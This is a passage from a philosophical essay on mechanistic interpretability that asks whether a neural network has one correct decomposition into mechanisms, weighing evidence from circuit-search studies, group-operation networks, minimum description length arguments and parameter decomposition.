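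| $x_1, x_2$ | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | Alice: $a_1, a_2$ | Bob: $b_1, b_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

These variants are meaningfully different because setting $a_1$ to 0 changes the answer only for the input (1,0), whereas setting either of Bob's signals to 0 changes it for both mixed inputs.

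Interventions don't distinguish the two readings either. Alice's signals are never both 1 in an ordinary run, but setting the neurons to (1,1,0) makes both 1, and the network outputs 1, as OR requires. Bob's signals are never both 0, but setting the neurons to (1,0,1) makes both 0, and the network outputs 0, as AND requires. Both readings predict the output for all eight ways of setting the three neurons to 0 or 1, if a signal of −1 counts as 0 and a signal of 2 counts as 1. Both also use only weighted sums, so restricting alignment maps to linear ones rules out neither.

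A monist could still reject both students' explanations in two ways. They could insist that the parts are the neurons, since each has a single clear meaning here, or they could count only what the next layer responds to. The output neuron responds to the single sum $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$, which already equals XOR on every input, so the second criterion leaves no intermediate signals for Alice and Bob to disagree about. The two criteria give different decompositions, and someone would have to justify choosing one. *Paper Spotlight* concludes that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective. This is a stronger claim than the example supports, because once someone has chosen a criterion, the weights determine which decomposition meets it.

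### Circuits with little in common in a language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for circuits that differ as much as possible. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using GPT-2 and the two-name completion task that Sutter and colleagues used. They treated the model as a graph with about 32,500 connections between its attention heads and blocks. They searched for a small set of connections that can do the task when all the others are set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

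Chen and colleagues found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both completed every sentence correctly. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appeared in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of connections of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits overlapped by between 5% and 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

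Other search methods were unstable too. One found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the sentences, and another did so when they changed the order in which it tested the attention heads. A third method's results depended heavily on what a circuit had to achieve. When a circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6%. When it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for all possible next words, the lowest overlap was 34%. The lenient test therefore explains some of the variety, but the search still found different circuits under the stricter test.

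Chen and colleagues also prove that circuits with little overlap must exist if the contributions of the connections are roughly additive and the model prefers its answer by a clear margin. There are so many possible sets of connections that some very different ones have almost the same total, and the margin ensures that a small difference in the total doesn't change the answer. Because the theorem concerns only the answers, it establishes only that several circuits can have behavioural faithfulness.

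### Redundant pieces of one mechanism

Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever at least one of two neurons is active, and both are active on some input. Either neuron alone is enough to produce the output, so there are two sufficient circuits with nothing in common. But there is only one complete account, which includes both neurons and says that either is enough. A monist can say the same about language models. If different circuits are redundant pieces of one mechanism, finding many circuits doesn't show that there are many complete accounts.

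Chen and colleagues' own results give this reply some support. They ran their search 20 times, and 11 connections appeared in every circuit despite the penalty for reuse. Random sets of the same sizes would almost certainly have had none in common. With only these 11 connections, the network completed more than 90% of the sentences correctly. With only three of them, which lead from the input through the first block and one late attention head to the output, it completed 86.7% correctly.

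Removing any one of these three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The three form a chain, so if they had no other use, removing a second connection after the first would not lower accuracy further. They must therefore also belong to other routes through the model, which a complete account would have to include.

Whether the model needs the chain depends on how one defines the task. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three connections, their search found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate on all the sentences. But when they divided the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, it found a good circuit for each group. Philosophers who hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon would expect this.

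The best evidence for the redundancy reply comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). They studied five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task, in which the model sees A B C D, some other words and then A B C, and has to predict D. They used five sets of words, four drawn from different frequency bands and one from a mixture of all four. They ran three searches for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

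Two circuits from the largest model typically shared less than 40% of the connections that appeared in either. Yet connections that the search found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same band also gave different circuits, which did equally well on each other's test sentences.

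These results would mean little if the method couldn't recognise two mechanisms when they exist, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first word. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different parts, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

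The paper's title is slightly stronger than its evidence supports. Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits might vary: the search is unreliable, many small circuits are interchangeable, or the model has several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two, and the researchers say the third remains possible. They also swapped activations between bands, and in all but the smallest model, the answer followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the activations may contain little more than the answer, so it reveals little about how the model computed that answer.

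*Confidence and the number of alternatives.* Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, followed up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". He asked how many neurons such a change needs and whether removing different neurons would also work. He used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar.

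For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Replacing all 12 made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common each produced the same preference.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the correct answer's score minus the first-step answer's score. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where this difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where it was larger. He chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, and the low-confidence questions may have differed in other ways too.

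The effects of the neurons roughly added up, so simple arithmetic can explain the pattern. If each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1, any four can reverse a lead of 3, so three separate groups of four will each do it. Reversing a lead of 7 takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. The mechanism in both cases is a sum of 12 contributions. On this explanation, the number of alternative circuits depends on how close the answer was to changing, which fits the redundancy reply. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* describes a similar pattern in small Boolean networks, where simpler tasks left one causal pathway with more redundant circuits.

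### What redundancy leaves unexplained

The redundancy reply makes the complete account much larger than a single circuit. In Chen and colleagues' 20 runs, the average circuit had about 3% of GPT-2's connections, but together the circuits covered about 23%, and the total grew as the researchers found more circuits. An account that includes every redundant route could include most of the model. It would be unique, because the architecture determines which connections exist, but it would explain little more than the full list of arithmetic operations. The monist therefore also needs a way to group the connections into parts.

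The choice of unit makes a large difference. Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions, restored every other outgoing connection of the same heads and blocks, and measured accuracy again. It rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of heads and blocks with circuits made of neurons, using 1,000 examples from six tasks. The circuits of heads and blocks were similar across inputs and even across unrelated tasks, while the circuits of neurons differed between tasks and even between inputs within a task.

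Redundancy best explains one of the four kinds of non-uniqueness in the XOR network, the multiple circuits. It can also explain some of the multiple locations, when one place holds a copy or a later stage of a signal in another. A complete account would list both places. Redundancy doesn't explain why two overlapping groups of neurons should both count as the location of the same variable.

Redundancy doesn't explain multiple readings of a single circuit, because the neurons and connections are the same in each, as they are for Alice and Bob. Their accounts can't be combined by listing all four signals as parts, because $a_1 + a_2$ and $b_1 + b_2 - 1$ are the same sum, which would then be counted twice. When two algorithms fit a network, it may be running them side by side in separate neurons, and the complete account would then include both. But if both algorithms match the same neurons,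 the monist needs some other reason to reject one.

### Two accounts of networks that learned group operations

Competing explanations sometimes turn out to be incomplete versions of the same explanation, as happened with networks that learned to combine the elements of a group. A mathematical group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, $x$ and $y$, and must identify the single rearrangement $xy$ that has the same effect as doing $y$ and then $x$.

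Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks use *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. On this account, the network converts $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them and finds the element whose matrix matches the product. The Fourier method for clock arithmetic is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

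Stander and colleagues then studied the same kind of network and concluded that it uses *cosets*. One coset is the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to position 3. If $y$ is in this set, and $x$ moves whatever is in position 3 to position 2, then $xy$ moves the first object to position 2. Enough facts of this kind determine the answer without any matrix multiplication. The two accounts seemed to describe different algorithms in the same network.

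Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. For rearrangements of five objects, the weights contain five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the matrix for each rearrangement shuffles these vectors. These matrices are the representation that Chughtai and colleagues had found. The rearrangements that move one given vector to another's place form a coset.

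Wu and colleagues describe each circuit by the score it gives to a possible answer $z$:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b - b')\big].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the matrix for a rearrangement, $x^{-1}$ undoes $x$, $a$ is a fixed vector, and $b$ and $b'$ each range over the five vectors. If $z$ is the correct answer, $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$ leaves every vector in place. The terms in which $b$ and $b'$ are the same vector are then zero, because ReLU gives 0. Any two different vectors are more than 90° apart, so $b^{\top}b'$ is negative, and the minus sign in front makes these terms positive. A wrong answer moves some vectors onto others, which makes some products large and positive, and the minus sign then lowers the score.

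To check the unified account, Wu and colleagues turned it into *compact proofs*. They wrote a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. Without an explanation, the program has to try all 14,400 pairs of inputs. A good explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy with less computation, and a false one can't raise the guarantee above the true accuracy. The unified account gave guarantees three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone.

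A monist can reasonably see this as a success, because a closer look at the weights showed how the two accounts fitted together. But it does not prove uniqueness. The guarantee fell short of 95% for more than half of the networks, and the method does not rule out a different explanation with equally good guarantees. The XOR readings in *Paper Spotlight*, which appeared the following year, are harder to reconcile in this way, because Alice's and Bob's readings both account for every weight in their network, whereas Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had each overlooked something in the weights.

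## The argument from the shortest description

One reason to prefer the three-gate circuit to a rival grouping of the same neurons was that its output rule had four cases instead of sixteen. A monist can generalize this preference for brevity by claiming that the correct decomposition of a network is the one that gives the shortest description of it. This criterion might settle disputes that interventions leave open. It also has a developed mathematical theory, because statisticians have used description length to choose between hypotheses since the 1970s.

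### Counting the bits

The *minimum description length principle*, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats learning from data as compressing it. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001, which a one-line program can print. The results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

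The simplest version of the principle uses a *two-part code*. To describe data $D$, one states a hypothesis $H$ and then whatever $H$ leaves open, at a total cost of

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

bits. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total. If the hypotheses are curves through a set of points, a very wiggly curve takes many bits to state but leaves little to correct, and a straight line is the reverse. For a decomposition, $L(H)$ is the cost of listing the components, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the cost of stating which components are active on each input, and how strongly.

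Leask and colleagues compare two dictionaries for a layer that represents nine equally common kinds of object, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. The first dictionary has six entries, one for each colour and each shape, and two are active at a time. The second has nine entries, such as "blue square", and one is active at a time. Both rebuild the activations exactly. If each entry takes 800 bits to write down, the first dictionary takes 4,800 bits and the second takes 7,200.

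It takes $\log_2 n$ bits on average to name one of $n$ equally likely items. If we name each active entry by its place in the list, an input takes $2\log_2 6 \approx 5.17$ bits with the six-entry dictionary and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits with the nine-entry one. The larger dictionary uses 2 fewer bits per input, so its total is shorter once there are more than 1,200 inputs. But with the six-entry dictionary we could also name one of the three colours and then one of the three shapes, which takes $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 = \log_2 9$ bits. Both dictionaries then use the same number of bits per input, and the smaller one always has the shorter total. Either way of naming the entries is reasonable, but above 1,200 inputs they give different answers about which dictionary gives the shorter description of the same layer.

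### The argument and its premises

The argument from the shortest description goes as follows.

1. Real structure in a network is what makes a short description of it possible.
2. The decomposition that best captures this structure is therefore the one that compresses most.
3. There is only one shortest description, apart from trivial variants.

So there is only one correct decomposition.

Premise 1 is well supported. No code can shorten more than one in 1,024 strings of a given length by ten bits or more, because there aren't enough short codewords. Substantial compression is therefore very unlikely to be luck, as long as the researcher chose the code before looking at the data. But the structure that makes the compression possible could be in the inputs rather than the network. If most of the squares in a collection of texts are blue, a single entry for "blue square" will save bits even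 if later layers of the network use colour and shape separately.

Premise 2 is a stronger claim than the principle's own developers make. Grünwald calls the principle a strategy for learning from data and writes that "a strategy cannot be true or false". Rissanen rejected the idea that the goal is to find a true state of nature. The usual reason to prefer simple hypotheses is that complex ones fit the noise in a small sample and then predict badly. This reason has much less force for a researcher who has a network's parameters, because she can produce as many noise-free activations as she likes.

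As a sanity check, Grünwald requires that if one of the hypotheses generated the data, a good method should find it, given enough data. This gives the monist only limited help, because a hypothesis here is a probability distribution over data. Two decompositions that both reproduce a network's activations exactly give the same distribution, so a method can pass the check without choosing between them.

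The shortest description can also leave out real mechanisms. A network might have a special response to one phrase that occurs once in a million texts. Describing this mechanism may take more bits than it saves, in which case the shortest approximately correct description will omit it.

### Choosing the size of a dictionary

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to sparse autoencoders. Training these autoencoders to use as few entries as possible has an absurd limit, which is a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation vector in the data. Description length counts against this, because naming an entry costs more when the list is longer. For a dictionary of $D$ entries with $L_0$ of them active on average, the cost per word or word fragment is at most about

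$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits used for each entry's strength.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three descriptions of a layer of GPT-2, with $B = 7$. A typical dictionary, with 25,000 entries and 65 active at a time, takes 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376. For the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for each possible text of 128 word fragments, they give 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied $B$ by $\log_2 D$ instead of adding it. Their formula gives about 2,006, so the typical dictionary still gives the shortest description, but by a smaller margin. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the typical dictionary captures only 93% of the variance in the activations while the other two descriptions are exact. It also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself once, which would be astronomical in the third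 case.

One experiment compared the description lengths of autoencoders of different sizes, all trained to the same error on images of handwritten digits. The widest autoencoder's entries looked like whole digits, and the narrowest one's looked like small fragments or dots. An autoencoder of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its entries looked like pen strokes. This result supports the monist, because the calculation picked out sensible parts without anyone judging how sensible they were.

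Ayonrinde and colleagues also worked out when feature splitting shortens a description. Suppose properties A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one entry for each property, or three entries for "A only", "B only" and "both". If we encode each entry separately, an entry active with probability $p$ takes $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits per input.

| | Two entries | Three entries |
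|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (both on 1% of inputs) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| A and B usually together (both on 8% of inputs) | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Which dictionary is better depends on how often A and B occur together in the data, and the network could be the same in both rows.

The difference between the columns also depends on encoding each entry separately. A code that takes account of which entries occur together needs 0.938 bits for either dictionary in the top row and 0.680 for either in the bottom row. In general, if the patterns of active entries in two dictionaries correspond one to one, the best possible code for the patterns has the same average length for both. Ayonrinde and colleagues encode entries separately because the people reading the description can't keep track of how thousands of entries interact.

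A code that nests one entry under another can be shorter than a code with separate entries. If "bird" and "other animal" are separate entries, the code has to send both values for every input. A nested code sends whether the input mentions an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird. If 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of these are birds, the nested code takes an average of 0.922 bits per input instead of 0.938. So the shortest description that uses separate entries may not be the shortest overall.

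Leask and colleagues found evidence that larger dictionaries contain information missing from smaller ones. They took eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries reduced the error, but others increased it because they duplicated something already there. Some of these duplicates closely resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Since "blue square" would belong under two broader entries at once, the dictionaries don't fit into a single tree, as they would if larger dictionaries simply split the entries of smaller ones.

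A small dictionary of 2,304 entries, trained on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152, rebuilt the larger dictionary's "Einstein" entry from entries that included science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of the small dictionary's entries used to rebuild an original entry picked the right original from five options 73% of the time. These breakdowns are partial, however, because the small dictionary accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

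The table helps check whether description length could still pick out the right dictionary size. It shows the results of applying Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula, again with $B = 7$, to the figures that Leask and colleagues report for four of their GPT-2 dictionaries.

| Entries | Average active | Reconstruction error | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 |
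| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

Each larger dictionary uses more bits and has a smaller error. Among these four, a researcher who accepts an error of 2.8 should choose the smallest, and one who accepts an error of only 1.5 should choose the one with 12,288 entries. The formula determines a size only after someone has decided how much error to allow. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

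### How much the language matters

A monist might hope that the choice of code makes little difference in the end. The *invariance theorem*, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, seems to support this. Let $K_A(s)$ be the length of the shortest program in language $A$ that prints the string $s$. For any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$, there is a constant $c$ such that

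$$|K_A(s) - K_B(s)| \le c \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $A$ written in $B$. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest $A$ program for $s$ gives a $B$ program for $s$, so $K_B(s)$ exceeds $K_A(s)$ by at most the interpreter's length. An interpreter for $B$ written in $A$ gives the corresponding bound in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

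The constant doesn't depend on $s$, but it can be larger than the difference in length between two rival decompositions. Suppose one decomposition takes 900 bits in language $A$, its rival takes 1,000, and $c$ is 500. In language $B$, the theorem allows the first to take as many as 1,400 bits and the second as few as 500. It guarantees the same order in both languages only if their lengths in $A$ differ by more than $2c$ (1,000 bits here).

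Which of Alice's and Bob's readings of the three-neuron XOR network is shorter depends on the gates in the language. In a language with AND, OR and NAND, Bob's reading takes three gates: NAND for "not both", OR for "at least one", and AND to combine them. Alice's takes four, because "$x_1$ but not $x_2$" has to be written as $x_1$ AND ($x_1$ NAND $x_2$). Her other signal can reuse the NAND gate but needs another AND, and an OR then combines the two signals. In a language with OR and BUT-NOT, where "$p$ BUT-NOT $q$" is 1 only if $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, Alice's reading takes three gates and Bob's takes four, even if he can relabel "not both" as "both".

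*Towards a Stable Definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity* (2008) describes how to alter a language so that one chosen string has a very short program, without changing how the language otherwise works. A researcher could use this method to give the full text of a favoured decomposition a very short program.

The monist can reply that the constant stops mattering when there is enough data. If one decomposition saves half a bit per input, it saves 500,000 bits over a million inputs, far more than the length of most interpreters. This reply works against rivals that differ on each input. But if both decompositions are exact, a short program can usually translate the active parts of one into those of the other. In a general-purpose language, the lengths of their best descriptions can then differ by no more than the length of that program, however many inputs there are. Savings that grow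 with the data, like the 2 bits per object in the colour and shape example, appear only under a more restricted code, and someone has to choose the restriction.

The same limit applies to codes designed for neural networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some two-part codes for transformers do as well as any other two-part code, up to an additive constant. It also notes considerable freedom in specifying such a code.

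Perhaps one language is more natural than the others. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tested a version of this idea, that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to imitate. He considered universal computers that imitate one another at random and looked for a stable long-run distribution, which would have given natural computers more weight. He proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all computers, and argued that every other attempt to remove the constants must fail too. Using a smaller class of computers can help.

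### When the shortest description is unique

Whether there is a single shortest description can depend on which descriptions one allows. For example, suppose a finite-state automaton has to accept every string of one or more a's and reject the empty string. It needs at least two states, a starting state that doesn't accept and another that does. Two different automata of this size work.

- One moves to the accepting state on the first a and stays there for any others.
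- The other stays in the starting state until the last a, which takes it to the accepting state.

Nothing in the string marks the last a, so the automaton that moves to the accepting state on the last a must be *nondeterministic*. When it reads an a in the starting state, it can either stay there or move, and it accepts a string if at least one possible path ends in the accepting state. Both automata have two states and two transitions, but renaming the states doesn't turn one into the other. After the first a, the nondeterministic automaton could be in either state, while the other must be in the accepting state.

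If only deterministic automata count, only the first remains. A theorem due to John Myhill and Anil Nerode shows that every set of strings a finite-state automaton can recognise has a smallest deterministic automaton that is unique up to the names of its states. Each state corresponds to a group of input strings with the same possible continuations, and the set of accepted strings fixes these groups. The smallest nondeterministic automaton for a set of strings is not always unique in this way.

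Although trained networks are normally deterministic, the deterministic half of this comparison gives a monist little support, because the smallest deterministic automaton depends only on which strings a system accepts. Two networks that accept the same strings by different methods have the same smallest automaton, which may not match how either of them works. A short description of what a network does can therefore be wrong about how it does it. For example, the shortest description of clock arithmetic is probably to add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is too large, but the small transformer that learned modular addition used a Fourier method.

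To avoid this, the description must also cover the network's internals. In some cases, several descriptions are then likely to tie for shortest. For example, you can write a rank-two matrix as a sum of two rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, all with the same number of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a language model has a space of equally good decompositions.

### Letting the theory or the network choose the code

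Grünwald's own answer to the charge of arbitrariness is that we are not allowed to use just any code. In the refined version of the principle, one starts with a class of hypotheses and compares each code with the best hypothesis in the class, chosen with hindsight. The right code is the one whose worst excess over that hypothesis is smallest. The resulting length is

$$L(D \mid \hat H) + \mathrm{COMP}(\mathcal{H}),$$

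where $\hat H$ is the best-fitting hypothesis and $\mathrm{COMP}(\mathcal{H})$ is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable hypotheses in the class $\mathcal{H}$. It doesn't depend on how anyone writes the hypotheses down.

The correction matters even for small models. In psychology, Fechner's law and Stevens' law both relate the physical intensity of a stimulus, such as a light, to how strong it seems, and each has two adjustable parameters. When researchers generated small samples from Fechner's law, Stevens' law fitted 67% of them better because it is more flexible. $\mathrm{COMP}$ accounts for this difference in flexibility, which a parameter count would not show. The refined version therefore rules out languages that someone has altered to favour one answer.

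Its drawback for the monist is that it measures whole classes and never specifies a particular hypothesis. A *prequential* code also avoids arbitrary choices but has the same drawback. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a two-part code for a neural network has to round the weights to some precision, which affects the result. A prequential code avoids this because the sender never transmits any weights. Instead, the sender and receiver train identical networks on the labels sent so far, and each new label takes fewer bits the better the current network predicts it. The prequential code and the earlier one both give a defensible number of bits, but neither gives a list of parts.

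A better reply for the monist is to take the description language from the network. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a reference computer amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, and that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a computer is. A network consists of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, so an encoding built from these operations is an obvious candidate. For parts made of weights, a rank-one matrix is a sensible unit of description length because it uses just one weighted sum. Nobody chose it to favour a particular decomposition, and it isn't tied to single neurons.

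### The cost of grouping parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used this unit to derive a method of decomposing weights from the minimum description length principle, alongside other conditions such as parameter-faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues later used a similar cost to group the rank-one pieces of their language model into larger components:

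$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big).$$

Here $k$ is the number of components, $s_i$ is the number of positions in the text where component $i$ matters to the output, and $r_i$ is the number of rank-one pieces in component $i$. Naming a component takes $\log_2 k$ bits each time it matters, which is enough for someone who already has the full list of components. Someone who wants to understand a single case also needs the pieces themselves, and each piece adds $\alpha$ bits.

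Take two pieces that each matter at $s$ positions, and let $co$ be the share of these positions where the other piece matters too. As separate components, they cost $2s(\log_2 k + \alpha)$. A merged component matters wherever either piece does, which is at $s(2 - co)$ positions, and it contains two pieces, so it costs $s(2 - co)(\log_2 k + 2\alpha)$. Merging is cheaper if

$$\alpha < \frac{co}{1 - co}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

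With 1,024 components, $\log_2 k$ is 10, so the threshold for $\alpha$ is 5 for a pair that coincides half the time and 45 for a pair that coincides 90% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 10, the first pair has a description length of $40s$ when separate and $45s$ when merged, so it stays separate. The second pair has a description length of $40s$ when separate and $33s$ when merged, so it becomes one component. Both pairs would merge at $\alpha = 4$, and neither would at $\alpha = 50$.

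The number of parts depends on $\alpha$, which the researcher sets. Braun and colleagues say it controls the resolution of the decomposition. When $\alpha$ is zero, the method merges everything and returns the whole network, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, only rank-one components remain. Bushnaq and colleagues explain their choice of $\alpha$ by how much they care about short descriptions of single cases. They didn't tune it carefully, and they rarely used the groups because the single pieces were already fairly easy to interpret.

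A monist can accept all this if $\alpha$ only selects a level in one fixed hierarchy, but $\alpha$ can do more than that. Suppose piece A matters at 120 positions, B at 100 and C at 40. A and B matter together at 60 positions, B and C at 40, and A and C at none. The table gives the total description length in bits if naming a component always takes 10 bits.

| Grouping | $\alpha = 4$ | $\alpha = 5$ | $\alpha = 6$ |
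|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 3,640 | 3,900 | 4,160 |
| A with B | 3,440 | 3,800 | 4,160 |
| B with C | 3,480 | 3,800 | 4,120 |
| All together | 3,520 | 4,000 | 4,480 |

For the same network and pieces, the grouping with the shortest description puts B with A when $\alpha$ is 4 and with C when $\alpha$ is 6. The two groupings tie when $\alpha$ is 5, and neither is a finer version of the other.

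If the monist tries to find the correct value of $\alpha$, the answer again depends on how much error the researcher accepts. In Braun and colleagues' derivation, $\alpha$ starts as the number of bits needed to record how strongly a piece affects the output, and a more precise record takes more bits.

Even with $\alpha$ settled, the method measures the length of the parameters in use, whereas researchers want a short account of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the first is "merely a proxy measure" for the second. The method assigns the same length to two sets of weights with the same number of rank-one pieces, even if one set interacts through the nonlinear functions in a more complicated way. Bushnaq and colleagues had already found that counting pieces fails when a single rank-one piece serves two unrelated circuits, so they added a penalty on frequently used pieces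 to make the method more likely to split it. They expect there may be other such cases and know of no general measure of how simple a component's computation is. Without one, nobody can calculate the description length on which the monist's argument depends.

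## The argument from the network's parameters

Anyone who decomposes a network's activations must choose a dictionary size, an acceptable error and a code, and the network supplies none of these. Its parameters may be a better place to look for parts, since together with the architecture they determine everything the network does. An argument for monism that starts from this fact needs four premises.

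1. The parameters do the computing, and the activations are its results on particular inputs.
2. If a decomposition's components add up to the network's own parameters, it can't bring in structure from elsewhere.
3. Suppose a few simple components are enough to produce the network's output on each input, and removing any combination of the others makes no difference. Those components are then the network's mechanisms.
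4. Only one set of components meets these conditions, apart from trivial variants.

The researchers who developed this approach defend the first three premises but don't argue for the fourth. Braun and colleagues think that components which meet their conditions should count as the network's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues call such components "strong candidates" for the ground-truth mechanisms, provided one can "accept philosophically that such mechanisms can be said to exist" outside toy models. A monist has to accept both that claim and premise 4.

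### The case against decomposing activations

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that methods that examine one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Statistical patterns in the inputs show up in the activations whether or not the network uses them.

A reader's comment on the post gives the example of a layer that only rotates a two-dimensional space, and whose inputs all happen to lie along a complicated curve. A sparse autoencoder will learn separate entries for different stretches of the curve, and a transcoder will match each stretch with its rotated version. But the layer applies the same rotation to every point, on the curve or off it. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that ordinary transcoders have this problem too.

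Another commenter doubted that such mismatches matter, because if a dictionary has entries for "red square" and "red circle" but the network uses "red", one can combine the effects of the two entries to get the effect of "red". Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that this defence works just as well for single neurons, which record the activations without error and from which one can calculate every other feature. In their view, the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the right combinations from the later computation. They conceded that they had no conclusive argument. Their examples establish that one layer's activations don't determine its parts, but the weights may not determine them either.

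Transcoders carry a further risk, because they can reproduce a layer's output through a different computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note, demonstrated this with a layer that replaces each input number with its absolute value. The layer uses two neurons per number, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned the same two units for each number. When one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra entry that activates on this input and produces the whole output at once.

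The original layer has no counterpart to this entry. The transcoder learns it because training penalises active entries, and the repeated input would otherwise need three. Olah found that such entries appear when the repetition and the penalty are together large enough. He almost eliminated them by also training the transcoder to match the layer's *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original layer, a small change to the first number affects only the first output, but near the repeated input, the extra entry makes the same change affect the first three outputs.

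Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, concludes more generally that computations are more fundamental than representations. Researchers usually identify features first and then look for the weights that connect them. Sharkey would instead start with mechanisms and define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. In a comment, Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's paragraphs and argued that they worked about as well, because one can also define a mechanism as a circuit of activation directions. Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition naturally resembles the older work whose problems it was meant to solve, but differs from it in important ways.

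The most important difference for the monist is that premise 2 requires the components to add up to the weights. Any combination of such components is itself a possible setting of the network's weights, so it runs on the same architecture with the same nonlinear functions. A transcoder, by contrast, may compute functions that the original architecture can't. But the requirement guarantees only the form of the components, since a component can contain almost anything if another cancels it.

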